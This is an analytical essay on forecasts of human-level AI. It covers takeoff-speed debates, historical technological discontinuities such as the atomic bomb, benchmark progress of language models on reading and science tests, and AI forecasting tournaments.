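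Yudkowsky's examples refute the general rule that almost finished technologies have almost their full effect, but they do not show that AI has a threshold of this kind or that developers would reach it late. Christiano's point about motives concerns that timing, and Yudkowsky concedes part of it. He finds it very plausible that general intelligence will first appear in a system less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he replies that developers could then give such a system a hundred times the computing power, and that nothing guarantees its further improvement would take years.

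Nine days later, in another conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work. He considers this especially reliable in large industries such as machine learning, where many people have already looked for easy gains. The point has become stronger since 2014 because far more people now work on AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

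An important insight could also come too early to cause a jump, because Bostrom's leapfrog requires the hardware to come first. *Secret sauce for intelligence* considers the possibility that researchers learn all the essential facts about intelligence while computers are still too slow to use them cheaply. Progress would then follow the falling price of computing power.

### What language models did to the content overhang

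In October 2014 a participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that could read extremely fast would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level, while it was still learning to read. The participant would also have been surprised if developers had left cheap, useful computers idle. If each new resource helps even a weak machine, developers will use it before machines reach human level, leaving little to cause a sudden jump at that point.

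Another participant answered that weak machines might be unable to read, so the whole library would still be unread when a better method arrived. The same participant then recognized that this answer assumes reading comes suddenly, so the overhang can make a jump bigger but cannot explain why there would be one. The participant also suggested that a human-level machine could earn or steal money to buy computers. That would matter for a few people working in a basement, but very little for a project with a government's budget.

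Language models have largely borne out the first participant's doubt about reading. They get their command of language from the text used in pretraining, and the early models still did many things badly after processing far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. This does not refute Bostrom's example, because he assumed his machine had a ten-year-old's understanding before it started reading the Library of Congress. But developers did not build language models in that order.

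Some of the overhang may remain. Bostrom's condition was that the machine had lacked access to the material or been unable to *digest* it. Yudkowsky argued in the 2021 exchange that GPT-3, an early OpenAI large language model, had memorised shallow patterns across huge datasets, which let it cover many subjects without understanding them deeply. If later models still miss much of what a person would learn from the same pages, a better learning method could extract a great deal more from text that developers have already used.

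Bostrom warned on page 77 that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which would leave little room to expand its computing power quickly. Language models have followed that path, since training one already occupies a vast number of chips. But even with all those chips in use, there could be a hardware overhang if somebody found a method that got the same result with a thousandth of the computing power. Developers could switch the chips to the new program, and would then have far more computing power to give it than any laboratory had when Bostrom wrote.

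## How often one idea makes a technology jump

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued from a handful of famous inventions, and each could find examples that supported his view. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to settle the question by counting how often technologies have jumped.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measures each discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a technology scored 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now scores 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the old rate had been 20 units a year, the same gain would have taken ten years, and the discontinuity would be five years.

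The researchers counted a jump as a discontinuity if it was worth more than ten years of progress, and as a large one if it was worth at least a hundred. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke from it.

The answer also depends on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships. But those ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

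### Ten large jumps

The researchers did not pick technologies at random. They looked for inventions with a reputation for suddenness and asked the public for more, and Discover magazine reported that they would pay $50 to $500 for a strong example. They ended up with 38 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events account for all of the large, robust ones. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them and suggests causes for most:

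| Event | What jumped | Years early | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unclear |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Telegraphs already worked on land |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Persistence after the first cable failed |
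| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted range more than accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Planes could at last fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Perhaps a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, a threshold and huge investment |
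| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets could at last fly far enough |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 | An unexpected class of materials |

A new idea or discovery was important in perhaps three of the ten jumps: the bomb, the superconductor and the bridge. The superconductor was more a lucky find than an insight, since physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity at such high temperatures. Grace leaves open whether insights cause jumps more often than steady work on known methods does.

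Transatlantic flight shows how a technology can jump without a new idea. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, and the speed record for the crossing jumped then because planes had gradually become much faster over those sixteen years.

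Several famous inventions caused no large, clear jump. Penicillin did not break the trend in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image-labelling contest persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, caused no large, clear jump either. This is a weak test, though, because the contest had only two earlier years of results.

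New ideas may matter more for the rate of progress that follows a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance fell and then stayed low for a while. Grace calls the link between rate changes and discontinuities a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, people who have just seen one jump should expect more fast progress.

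AI Impacts treats the rates of jumps it found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because its researchers went looking for jumps. The rates are also biased somewhat downward, because the data for some trends cover only a short period and may miss earlier jumps.

In the study, each trend had on average one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, which implies about a 2 per cent chance of one in any twenty-year period. But these discontinuities supplied 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. The 14 per cent figure is more useful for estimating whether machines will pass the human level in a jump, because that question is about a point on the scale of progress rather than a period of time. If AI progress jumped as much as these trends did, the chance would be about one in seven.

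That estimate also depends on the measure. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. Trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other trends averaged 0.7. Competence at nearly every intellectual task is a much broader measure than ship size, so a sudden jump on one AI test is more plausible than a sudden jump in general ability.

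### From the traffic light to the bomb

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in the study, and they are Russell's main example of a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls the chain reaction "the key idea behind atomic bombs". But the bomb came nearly twelve years after the idea, and for the first five of those years Szilard could not make the idea work.

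Historians disagree about whether Rutherford meant what he said. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might work better than the proton beams he was dismissing. Jenkin thinks Rutherford's later dismissals were meant to "disguise and postpone" a dreadful weapon. Graham Farmelo, in a lecture at Oxford, treats Rutherford's scepticism as sincere and says he had twice publicly dismissed H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs.

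If Jenkin is right, Rutherford is a poor example of an expert who failed to see what was coming, but there are others. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he could not interest the London physicists he approached. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he would have no luck in England with "such fantastic ideas".

Szilard's idea was that if some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know of any such element or how to look for one. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed unstable only because physicists were using the wrong figure for the mass of helium. He then thought of hiring somebody to test all 92 elements, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000. Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

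The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes on his blog, Restricted Data, that Szilard's 1934 patent describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor. In one proposed chain, carbon absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together and emits a single neutron, then beryllium absorbs that neutron and emits another pair. Each reaction would cause only one more, so the chain would never grow. Szilard also considered a reaction in which one neutron produced two, but the beryllium reaction he suggested would have used up energy. An early draft named uranium and thorium as possible materials, but he dropped the passage. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable at the time not to take the patent seriously.

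In 1938 Szilard tested indium, which did not work either, and on 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium breaks apart when it absorbs a neutron. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realizing it. Farmelo calls the discovery of fission "a complete bombshell" and says it was almost entirely unexpected.

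Szilard heard the news in January and immediately saw that the fragments ought to emit neutrons. Fermi and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris independently had the same idea. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon at Columbia University, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Szilard had spent five years looking for the right element, and once somebody else found it, three groups reached the next step within weeks. Szilard's walk gave him a head start, and Wellerstein thinks it left him uniquely ready to understand fission, but it probably did little to change when physicists discovered that a chain reaction was possible.

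The rest was slower. Szilard and Fermi first tried uranium in water, and Szilard's calculations did not point to graphite until July 1939. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler had shown that the easily split form of uranium was the rare isotope uranium-235, and Bohr thought that separating enough of it for a bomb would take the resources of a whole country. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out what would happen if someone did. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) describes their memorandum as a six-page document whose significance few people would have foreseen. Fermi's team started the world's first reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942, initially at about half a watt. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, after a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money.

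Several of these steps were sudden, but in different ways. Szilard's idea came in a moment but changed no measured trend. The discovery of fission surprised almost every physicist but didn't immediately let anyone generate more power. The bomb broke the trend in explosives, though the people building it had expected it for years. Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, the best explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another 11 doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old rate. AI Impacts calculates about 7,000.

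The discovery of fission resembles the last key insight Bostrom describes more closely than Szilard's idea of a chain reaction does, since much of the necessary physics was already in place when Hahn and Strassmann made it. The first bomb still took another six and a half years, largely because there was no existing stock of separated uranium. But a better learning algorithm might run within days on chips already in data centres, so the slow progress from fission to the bomb is only weak evidence that progress in AI would also be slow.

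### Deep insights or accumulated content

Whether AI could advance faster than the bomb did depends partly on what intelligence consists of. In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought a small team with a few deep insights might build a machine that improved itself until it outclassed the rest of the world. Hanson thought a mind was useful mainly because of its huge stock of facts, skills and special methods, which no single discovery could supply.

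Hanson pointed out that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each greatly sped up growth, and that another change of that size might make the economy double every month or even every week. But he expected the gains to spread across many firms and countries, as they had with industry.

He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a computer. Yudkowsky considered these entries little more than labels, because the machine could not acquire that knowledge for itself. Yudkowsky cared about the ability to learn, and thought a mind with the right design could pick up the content on its own.

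Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that intelligence is just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. A system that does well on a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a much better system would need thousands of much better modules. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He compared Bostrom's readers to people in the year 1000 who have heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron, and who might imagine a single blacksmith forging it.

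People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and some people think this pattern, called the general factor, shows that intelligence is one thing. Hanson replies that the same pattern would appear if mental modules varied independently, as long as most tasks used many of them. But he accepts that computer copies of human brains could arrive suddenly, because a copy that almost works is not very useful.

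Hanson mainly asked how one project could innovate so much faster than all the others combined. This is a good objection to the idea that a single laboratory would take over the world, but a weaker one to Bostrom's leapfrog, because every laboratory might jump at once if the last insight leaked or its developers published it. Only the claim about thousands of modules makes the jump itself unlikely.

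Yudkowsky's best evidence against that claim came in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero. Earlier Go programs had relied on records of human games and on features that programmers had designed. AlphaGo Zero had only the rules, a single neural network and a search procedure, and after three days of playing against itself it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a former world champion. A vast amount of human knowledge about Go had proved unnecessary. Hanson answered that Go was one narrow task, and that a good general tool for board games did not show that one tool would be enough for everything.

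Language models have since shown that each of them was partly right. One network, trained by one procedure, can translate, write programs and discuss case law, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's picture of modules that people improve one by one. He also guessed in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks far too slow. But the network needs an enormous amount of text to learn these things, so he was right that content matters, though he underestimated how much of it a machine could collect for itself.

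### Is AI research unusually lumpy?

Around 2019 Hanson tried another test, using citation data. Progress is lumpy when a few big advances account for much of it. If progress in AI were unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive a larger share of citations in AI than in other fields. Hanson concluded that they do not. In every field a small number of papers receive a great many citations, and AI looked much like the rest.

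This is some evidence against treating AI as a special case, but citations measure how often researchers mention a paper, not how much better it made anything work. A useful dataset can be cited more than a deep idea, and researchers stop citing an idea once it is in the textbooks. More importantly, if citations follow much the same pattern in every field, they follow it in physics too, and physics led to the atomic bomb, so a field with an ordinary distribution of citations can still produce an extraordinary jump.

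Yudkowsky had made a more general objection to this kind of argument in 2008. He said that past cases are a good guide when the new case is like them, so a student guessing when a thesis will be finished should ask how long other students took. But he did not think any earlier invention was similar enough to a machine that could improve its own intelligence. His own favourite comparison, however, was the evolution of humans from apes, which is a single case, and natural selection works very differently from an AI company.

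AI Impacts' figure of one in seven is still a better starting point than zero or near certainty. It should lower the confidence of anyone who thinks large jumps never happen, and anyone who thinks they are normal should need a specific reason to expect one in AI. The figure is not such a reason, because the history of ships or explosives cannot show whether general intelligence has a threshold.

Measuring the parts of a technology can sometimes predict a jump better than a base rate can. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must travel at about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any plane in 1957. Grace observes that someone who had plotted rocket speeds separately, and seen them rising faster than plane speeds, could have predicted the jump. A chart showing only the fastest way to send a weapon across the ocean would not have included rockets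 until they became the fastest.

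## Understanding language and common sense

Grace's rocket example suggests tracking the parts of human-level AI separately, and language is a part that researchers have tested for years. It is also the first problem on Russell's list. He expected that a machine that could read would learn quickly, partly because words already contain so much knowledge. On page 79 he compares copper with "arglebarglium", his invented name for an equally large collection of randomly chosen atoms. There are useful general laws about how copper melts, bends and conducts electricity, but almost nothing to say about arglebarglium. People worked out long ago which things belong together, and their vocabulary records the results, so a machine that learned the language would not have to sort the world from scratch.

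The obstacle is that reading and knowledge depend on each other. Russell illustrates this on page 80 with a question from a fourth-grade test, for children of about nine. Some fourth graders are planning a roller-skate race, and the pupil must choose the best surface from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass. Pupils aren't told that the race is between children wearing skates, not the skates themselves, or that the surface is for the skaters, not the spectators. They already know this, but a machine would have to learn it, largely by reading.

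Russell says that when a machine starts with easy texts and uses what it learns to read harder ones, its reading tends to get worse. It misreads a text, learns something false, and then misreads the next text because of it.

His evidence is NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a Carnegie Mellon program that began reading the web in January 2010. Its developers gave it a few hundred categories, such as sports and cities, with about a dozen examples of each. It looked for phrases and page layouts that appeared with the examples, used them to find new members, and retrained itself on the results. By 2018 it had collected over 120 million beliefs but had confidence in only 3 per cent of them. Some were true, such as that the Maple Leafs play hockey, but others were false, such as that "Nepal is a country also known as United States" and that value is an agricultural product. NELL also classified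 phrases ending in "layer" as positions in sports teams, including "cloud layer".

The 3 per cent figure makes NELL look a little worse than it was. NELL had too little support for the other 97 per cent, but they were not necessarily false. Its reading became more accurate over the years, though it needed tens of thousands of corrections from people. NELL is good evidence that the spiral was hard to turn upwards, but it did not simply get worse.

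Russell's other test is much harder than the roller-skate question. A machine would have to read every document available up to the end of 1973, then predict and explain the probable outcome of the Watergate impeachment process against President Nixon. IBM's Watson could pick out clearly stated facts, but it could not put together a long chain of reasoning from many sources. Russell considered the Watergate task well beyond the systems of 2019.

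Russell doubted that a single breakthrough would solve the language problem, and he thought entering a good deal of knowledge by hand would certainly help.

### How predicting words got round the circle

Language models avoided the circle without anyone entering facts by hand. NELL had learned largely from its own conclusions, so a false conclusion could become part of the standard for judging later ones. Pretraining checks each predicted word against the word the writer used, so a network with random weights and no knowledge can start learning immediately.

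Once the network has learned common phrases and grammar, further improvement often requires knowledge of the world. Suppose a story reads, "The children had their roller skates on, but sand lay all over the playground, so they went to race in the". Both "sea" and "car park" would be grammatical. A network will predict this passage better if its weights somehow reflect that skates need a hard surface, and training moves the weights in that direction. What the network learns from easy passages then helps it with harder ones, which is the upward spiral that Russell wanted.

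The network can still learn something false from one page. But the algorithm also checks the network's predictions against the next page about skating, written by someone else, so many mistakes shrink instead of multiplying. Training also doesn't require a final interpretation of an ambiguous sentence, because each passage changes the weights only slightly.

A model trained to predict text learns tasks as well as facts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) points out that varied web pages contain natural demonstrations of many tasks. A page may have a question followed by its answer, or an English sentence followed by its French translation. To predict the second part well, a model has to get better at answering questions or translating.

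This training works partly because learning what people are likely to write is easier than collecting true statements, which NELL was built to do. But people write many false things. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) still warned that OpenAI's best model made up facts and made reasoning errors.

### From guessing to near-perfect scores

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, about eight months before *Human Compatible* came out. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could write a coherent page, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar subjects, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

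One common test of language and common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, asks what a pronoun refers to. In "Mary lent Jane an umbrella because she had a spare one", "she" is Mary. If the sentence ends "because she had forgotten hers", "she" is Jane. The grammar is the same in both, so the reader has to know something about lending umbrellas. GPT-2 got 70.7 per cent right. The previous record OpenAI lists was 63.7 per cent, and people score at least 92 per cent.

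School science has a longer record. In 2014 the Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, started Project Aristo, which Russell mentions as a serious effort, to answer questions like the one about roller skates. Its first system scored well below 50 per cent on fourth-grade tests. By 2016 the best AI system reached 59.3 per cent on an eighth-grade exam. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) then introduced ARC, a set of 7,787 school science questions. Its harder part, the Challenge Set, contains only questions that both a search program and a program that counted which words occur together got wrong. None of the systems tested on it, including leading neural networks, did clearly better than guessing.

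In September 2019, weeks before Russell's book, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo had scored 91.6 per cent on eighth-grade questions and over 83 per cent on twelfth-grade ones. Some of Aristo's eight programs searched for sentences that stated the answer, and others extracted facts from text and reasoned over them, somewhat as NELL did. But the two programs built on language models contributed most of the success.

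The result covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam, but it was solid within those limits. Aristo averaged about 93 per cent on exams from 2017 to 2019, which had not existed when the project began. A version trained on the answer options alone, without the questions, got only 38 per cent right, so the wording of the options revealed little about the correct answers. The researchers also added four more wrong answers to each question, choosing ones that fooled Aristo, and its scores fell by only about 10 per cent.

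Aristo's developers had trained it specifically on science questions. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI introduced in May 2020, had no such training and learned each task from a few examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 51.5 per cent on the ARC Challenge Set, against 78.5 for the best specially trained system. In 2020 a general model could do many language tasks but was often much worse than a specialised system. The table shows how quickly that changed. WinoGrande is a harder version of the pronoun test, with sentences chosen to be difficult for machines.

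| Date | System | Winograd | WinoGrande | ARC Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Several earlier systems | – | – | About 25% (guessing) |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | – | – |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.6% | 77.7% | 51.5% |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | – | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | – | 87.5% | 96.3% |
| – | People | At least 92% | 94.0% | – |

On the science questions, general models gained about 45 percentage points in less than three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and three-quarters of that gain came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Scores on WinoGrande rose by only ten points over the same period, and GPT-4 still scored below people. The gains look smaller if specialised systems are counted, because the best of them had already reached 90 per cent on the original pronoun test by the time GPT-3 appeared. GPT-4's larger achievement was to outperform nearly all the specialised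 systems as a single model.

OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on exams written for people. It scored around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI scored the exams with and without the questions it found in the training text, and reported the lower score. The ability seems to come from pretraining, since the base model did as well on average on multiple-choice questions as the version with further training.

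Progress was still uneven. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, although the pronoun test seems at least as hard. GPT-4 scored two out of five on school exams in English language and English literature, the same as GPT-3.5.

Russell made a good forecast when he told Woodson that researchers would work out language imperfectly during the 2020s. He was also right that progress would take several steps, but he expected those steps to involve hand-entered facts and better formal representations, neither of which the language models needed.

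### The Watergate test today

Nobody can give the Watergate test to an ordinary language model, because its training data includes Nixon's resignation in August 1974. The exact test would need a model trained only on text from before 1974. Questions about newer events have the same problem once the outcomes are known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, casts doubt on several claims that AI beats top forecasters, because those claims rest on questions with known answers, which can leak into the text the model uses.

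Forecasting tournaments avoid this by asking about events that have not happened yet. As Epoch AI observes, nobody can have trained a model on those answers. The model still has to read what is available and judge how things will turn out, which is much of what Russell described.

One such test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. In July 2026 several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent documents and discards the irrelevant ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and sets a final probability.

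Half of the ForecastBench score comes from data series such as share prices, where a machine has an advantage because it can look up many figures quickly. The other half comes from prediction markets, which often ask about one-off events and so are more like the Watergate case. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those too, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

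Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute is comparing new machines with an old human score. The institute adjusts for this statistically but admits that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound.

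A separate series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus addresses this, because people and machines there predict the same new events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well. The machines scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. They then recovered to −1.3 in spring 2026 and −0.3 in summer 2026, a gap far too small to count as a human win. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

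These scores are noisy, so the drop in 2025 may not mean that the machines got worse. Still, nearly all of the improvement came within about a year, which surprised people who follow the subject closely. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasted the views of the forecaster Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best people, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. AI took nine months to do so on ForecastBench. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws his claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support his change of view.

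Watergate was harder than most tournament questions in some ways. The process took many months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most questions resolved so far had short deadlines or concerned data series. An analyst in 1973 would also have wanted to know how Nixon's chances would change if a court made him hand over his tapes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists such conditional forecasts among the things researchers still have to test. Tournaments also score only the probability, while Russell asked for explanations too. AI could probably forecast an event like Watergate well today, but there is less evidence that it could explain the forecast well.

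### Is it real understanding?

In his interview with getAbstract, Russell said that machines lacked "real, rather than superficial, understanding of human language". Some people think this is still true, and that high scores only make the problem harder to notice.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis gave a good argument for this view before language models could do well on exams, and Clark and colleagues take it seriously in discussing their own result. People write exams for other people, so they leave out whatever everybody can do, such as counting a few objects, putting events in order or noticing that a situation is impossible. A child who passes a science exam can almost certainly do these things. A machine might pass without being able to do them, so the same score is weaker evidence about the machine. In one respect the argument is stronger against today's models, because they have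 read far more than any child and have probably seen many similar questions.

Aristo's mistakes fit this argument. In 2020 the researchers tested it on very short stories. In one, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk, and Aristo had to say how many objects he was holding. It got 6 per cent of these questions right, which is worse than guessing. When asked roughly how long the Moon takes to go round the Earth, it chose 365 days over 30, although it had read in several places that the answer is about 27.3 days.

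Other results are hard to explain if Aristo was only matching similar words. Without any special training, it got 94 per cent right on questions such as which of four people is *not* tall. It got 98 per cent when it had to find the person with two given properties, and 80 per cent with five. In another test, it had to answer a question correctly and then change its answer when the researchers reversed a key word, for example from "negative" to "positive". It did both in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The two versions of each question are almost identical, so a program that only matched similar words should have kept its first answer much more often.

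Clark and colleagues conclude that Aristo was doing some kind of reasoning, though not in the systematic way a person would. They add that it could do all these tests almost perfectly, including the counting, after training on them. Both sides can cite this result, because the network was evidently able to learn to count but needed separate training to do it, which a child who can pass eighth-grade science does not.

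Since then, particular failures have been a poor guide to what models cannot do. De Neufville doubted that language models could have original insights near the limits of human knowledge until they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Models' ability to forecast is also good evidence that they do not merely repeat what they have read, because nobody has written down the outcome of next month's election. They could still be combining familiar patterns skilfully, but much human forecasting may work that way too.

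The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the book, Russell says a machine should be able to read, gain knowledge, and use it to answer questions that no single text answers. Exams and tournaments test this directly, and AI now does most of it about as well as capable people. Davis's argument is about whether those abilities carry over to simple tasks that nobody thought to include, and more varied tests can settle that. But "real" understanding may also mean that the machine reaches its answers in something like the way people do. Test scores cannot settle that, because very different processes can give the same answers, so researchers would have to examine what happens inside the network. Human-level AI does not require this kind of understanding, because a machine only has to do the tasks well, by whatever process.

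## Cumulative learning of concepts and theories

A machine that reads well can acquire what people already know, but scientists and ordinary people also add to that knowledge. Adding to knowledge is the second problem on Russell's list, and he illustrates it with the detection of gravitational waves from two black holes that collided about 1.4 billion years ago. The waves reached the Earth on 14 September 2015 and stretched and squeezed space by about one part in 2.5 sextillion, which is like changing the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, by the width of a hair. Two American detectors registered the change, and physicists recognised it because they had used Einstein's general relativity to work out what shape of wave such a collision would produce.

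Einstein's theory depended on concepts such as mass, acceleration and electromagnetic waves, which other people had developed over centuries. Russell therefore writes that purely data-driven learning, which would have to skip that history, "cannot be done".

### Baseball games and doubles

A machine that learns from raw data has no prior information about which data matter. To predict traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge, it should use the day of the week and the baseball schedule and ignore the masses of black holes. To predict a gravitational wave, it should do the opposite. In 2019 engineers usually made these choices for the machine. People can often make them without being experts, because they know roughly what kinds of things affect traffic. In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman called this sort of knowledge an overhypothesis. It identifies which explanations are worth considering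 but doesn't predict how bad the traffic will be. Russell thought AI researchers had only rudimentary ideas about how a machine could form overhypotheses itself.

His other example is a robot that learns backgammon by watching people play. It notices that a player usually moves at most two pieces but occasionally moves three or four, always after one of six rolls, from 1-1 and 2-2 up to 6-6. Instead of memorising six exceptions, the robot can cover them all with one short rule if its program can define a new term, "doubles", for two dice that show the same number. Russell uses the example to argue against philosophers who attributed new concepts to intuition, insight and inspiration, which they thought no procedure could explain. A program can invent a concept by searching through possible definitions.

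Such programs existed in 2019 but could handle only fairly simple cases, because the number of possible definitions grows quickly. If a program has 50 basic terms and each definition combines three of them, it has 125,000 definitions to consider. If the next definition can also use any of those, it has about two quadrillion.

Detecting the black holes took three abilities. The physicists used inherited knowledge to learn something new, earlier physicists had formed the concepts this required, and all of them had kept what they learned, in their heads and in print, long enough for others to build on it. Language models now have these abilities to very different degrees.

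### Using inherited knowledge

Language models can pick up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an example with an invented verb. The researchers told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles", correctly using the word as a noun although the definition was for a verb.

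Pretraining encourages this because writers often introduce something new and then rely on it. If we learn on page 10 of a novel that Aunt Vera is allergic to cats, a network that can use that fact will better predict what happens when a kitten turns up on page 200. The fact is true only in that novel, so storing it in the weights would help little. Training gradually builds a general procedure for using whatever the earlier pages have established, which helps with every novel.

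A harder test used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *Gemini 1.5*, Google's Gemini Team (2024) gave a model a reference grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and some 400 translated sentences. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all the benefit in the models they tested came from the book's example sentences, and very little from its explanations of grammar. This matters for Russell's problem because a physicist needs to learn from theory as well as from worked examples. However, this second study tested small models from 2024.

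AI models can still be surprisingly bad at learning from examples. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of the group's graphics and had to design a new one in the same style. Its chart was cluttered with far too much information, while the group's designer made a simple one. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required picking up a pattern from examples.

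Overhypotheses have turned out to be much less of a problem than Russell expected. A language model asked what might affect traffic on the Bay Bridge will mention baseball games, because people have written about traffic after baseball games. Pretraining gives a deep network a great deal of prior knowledge without engineers having to build it in, and the network can apply that knowledge to new problems. Russell thought that engineers could at best build in some very weak forms of prior knowledge.

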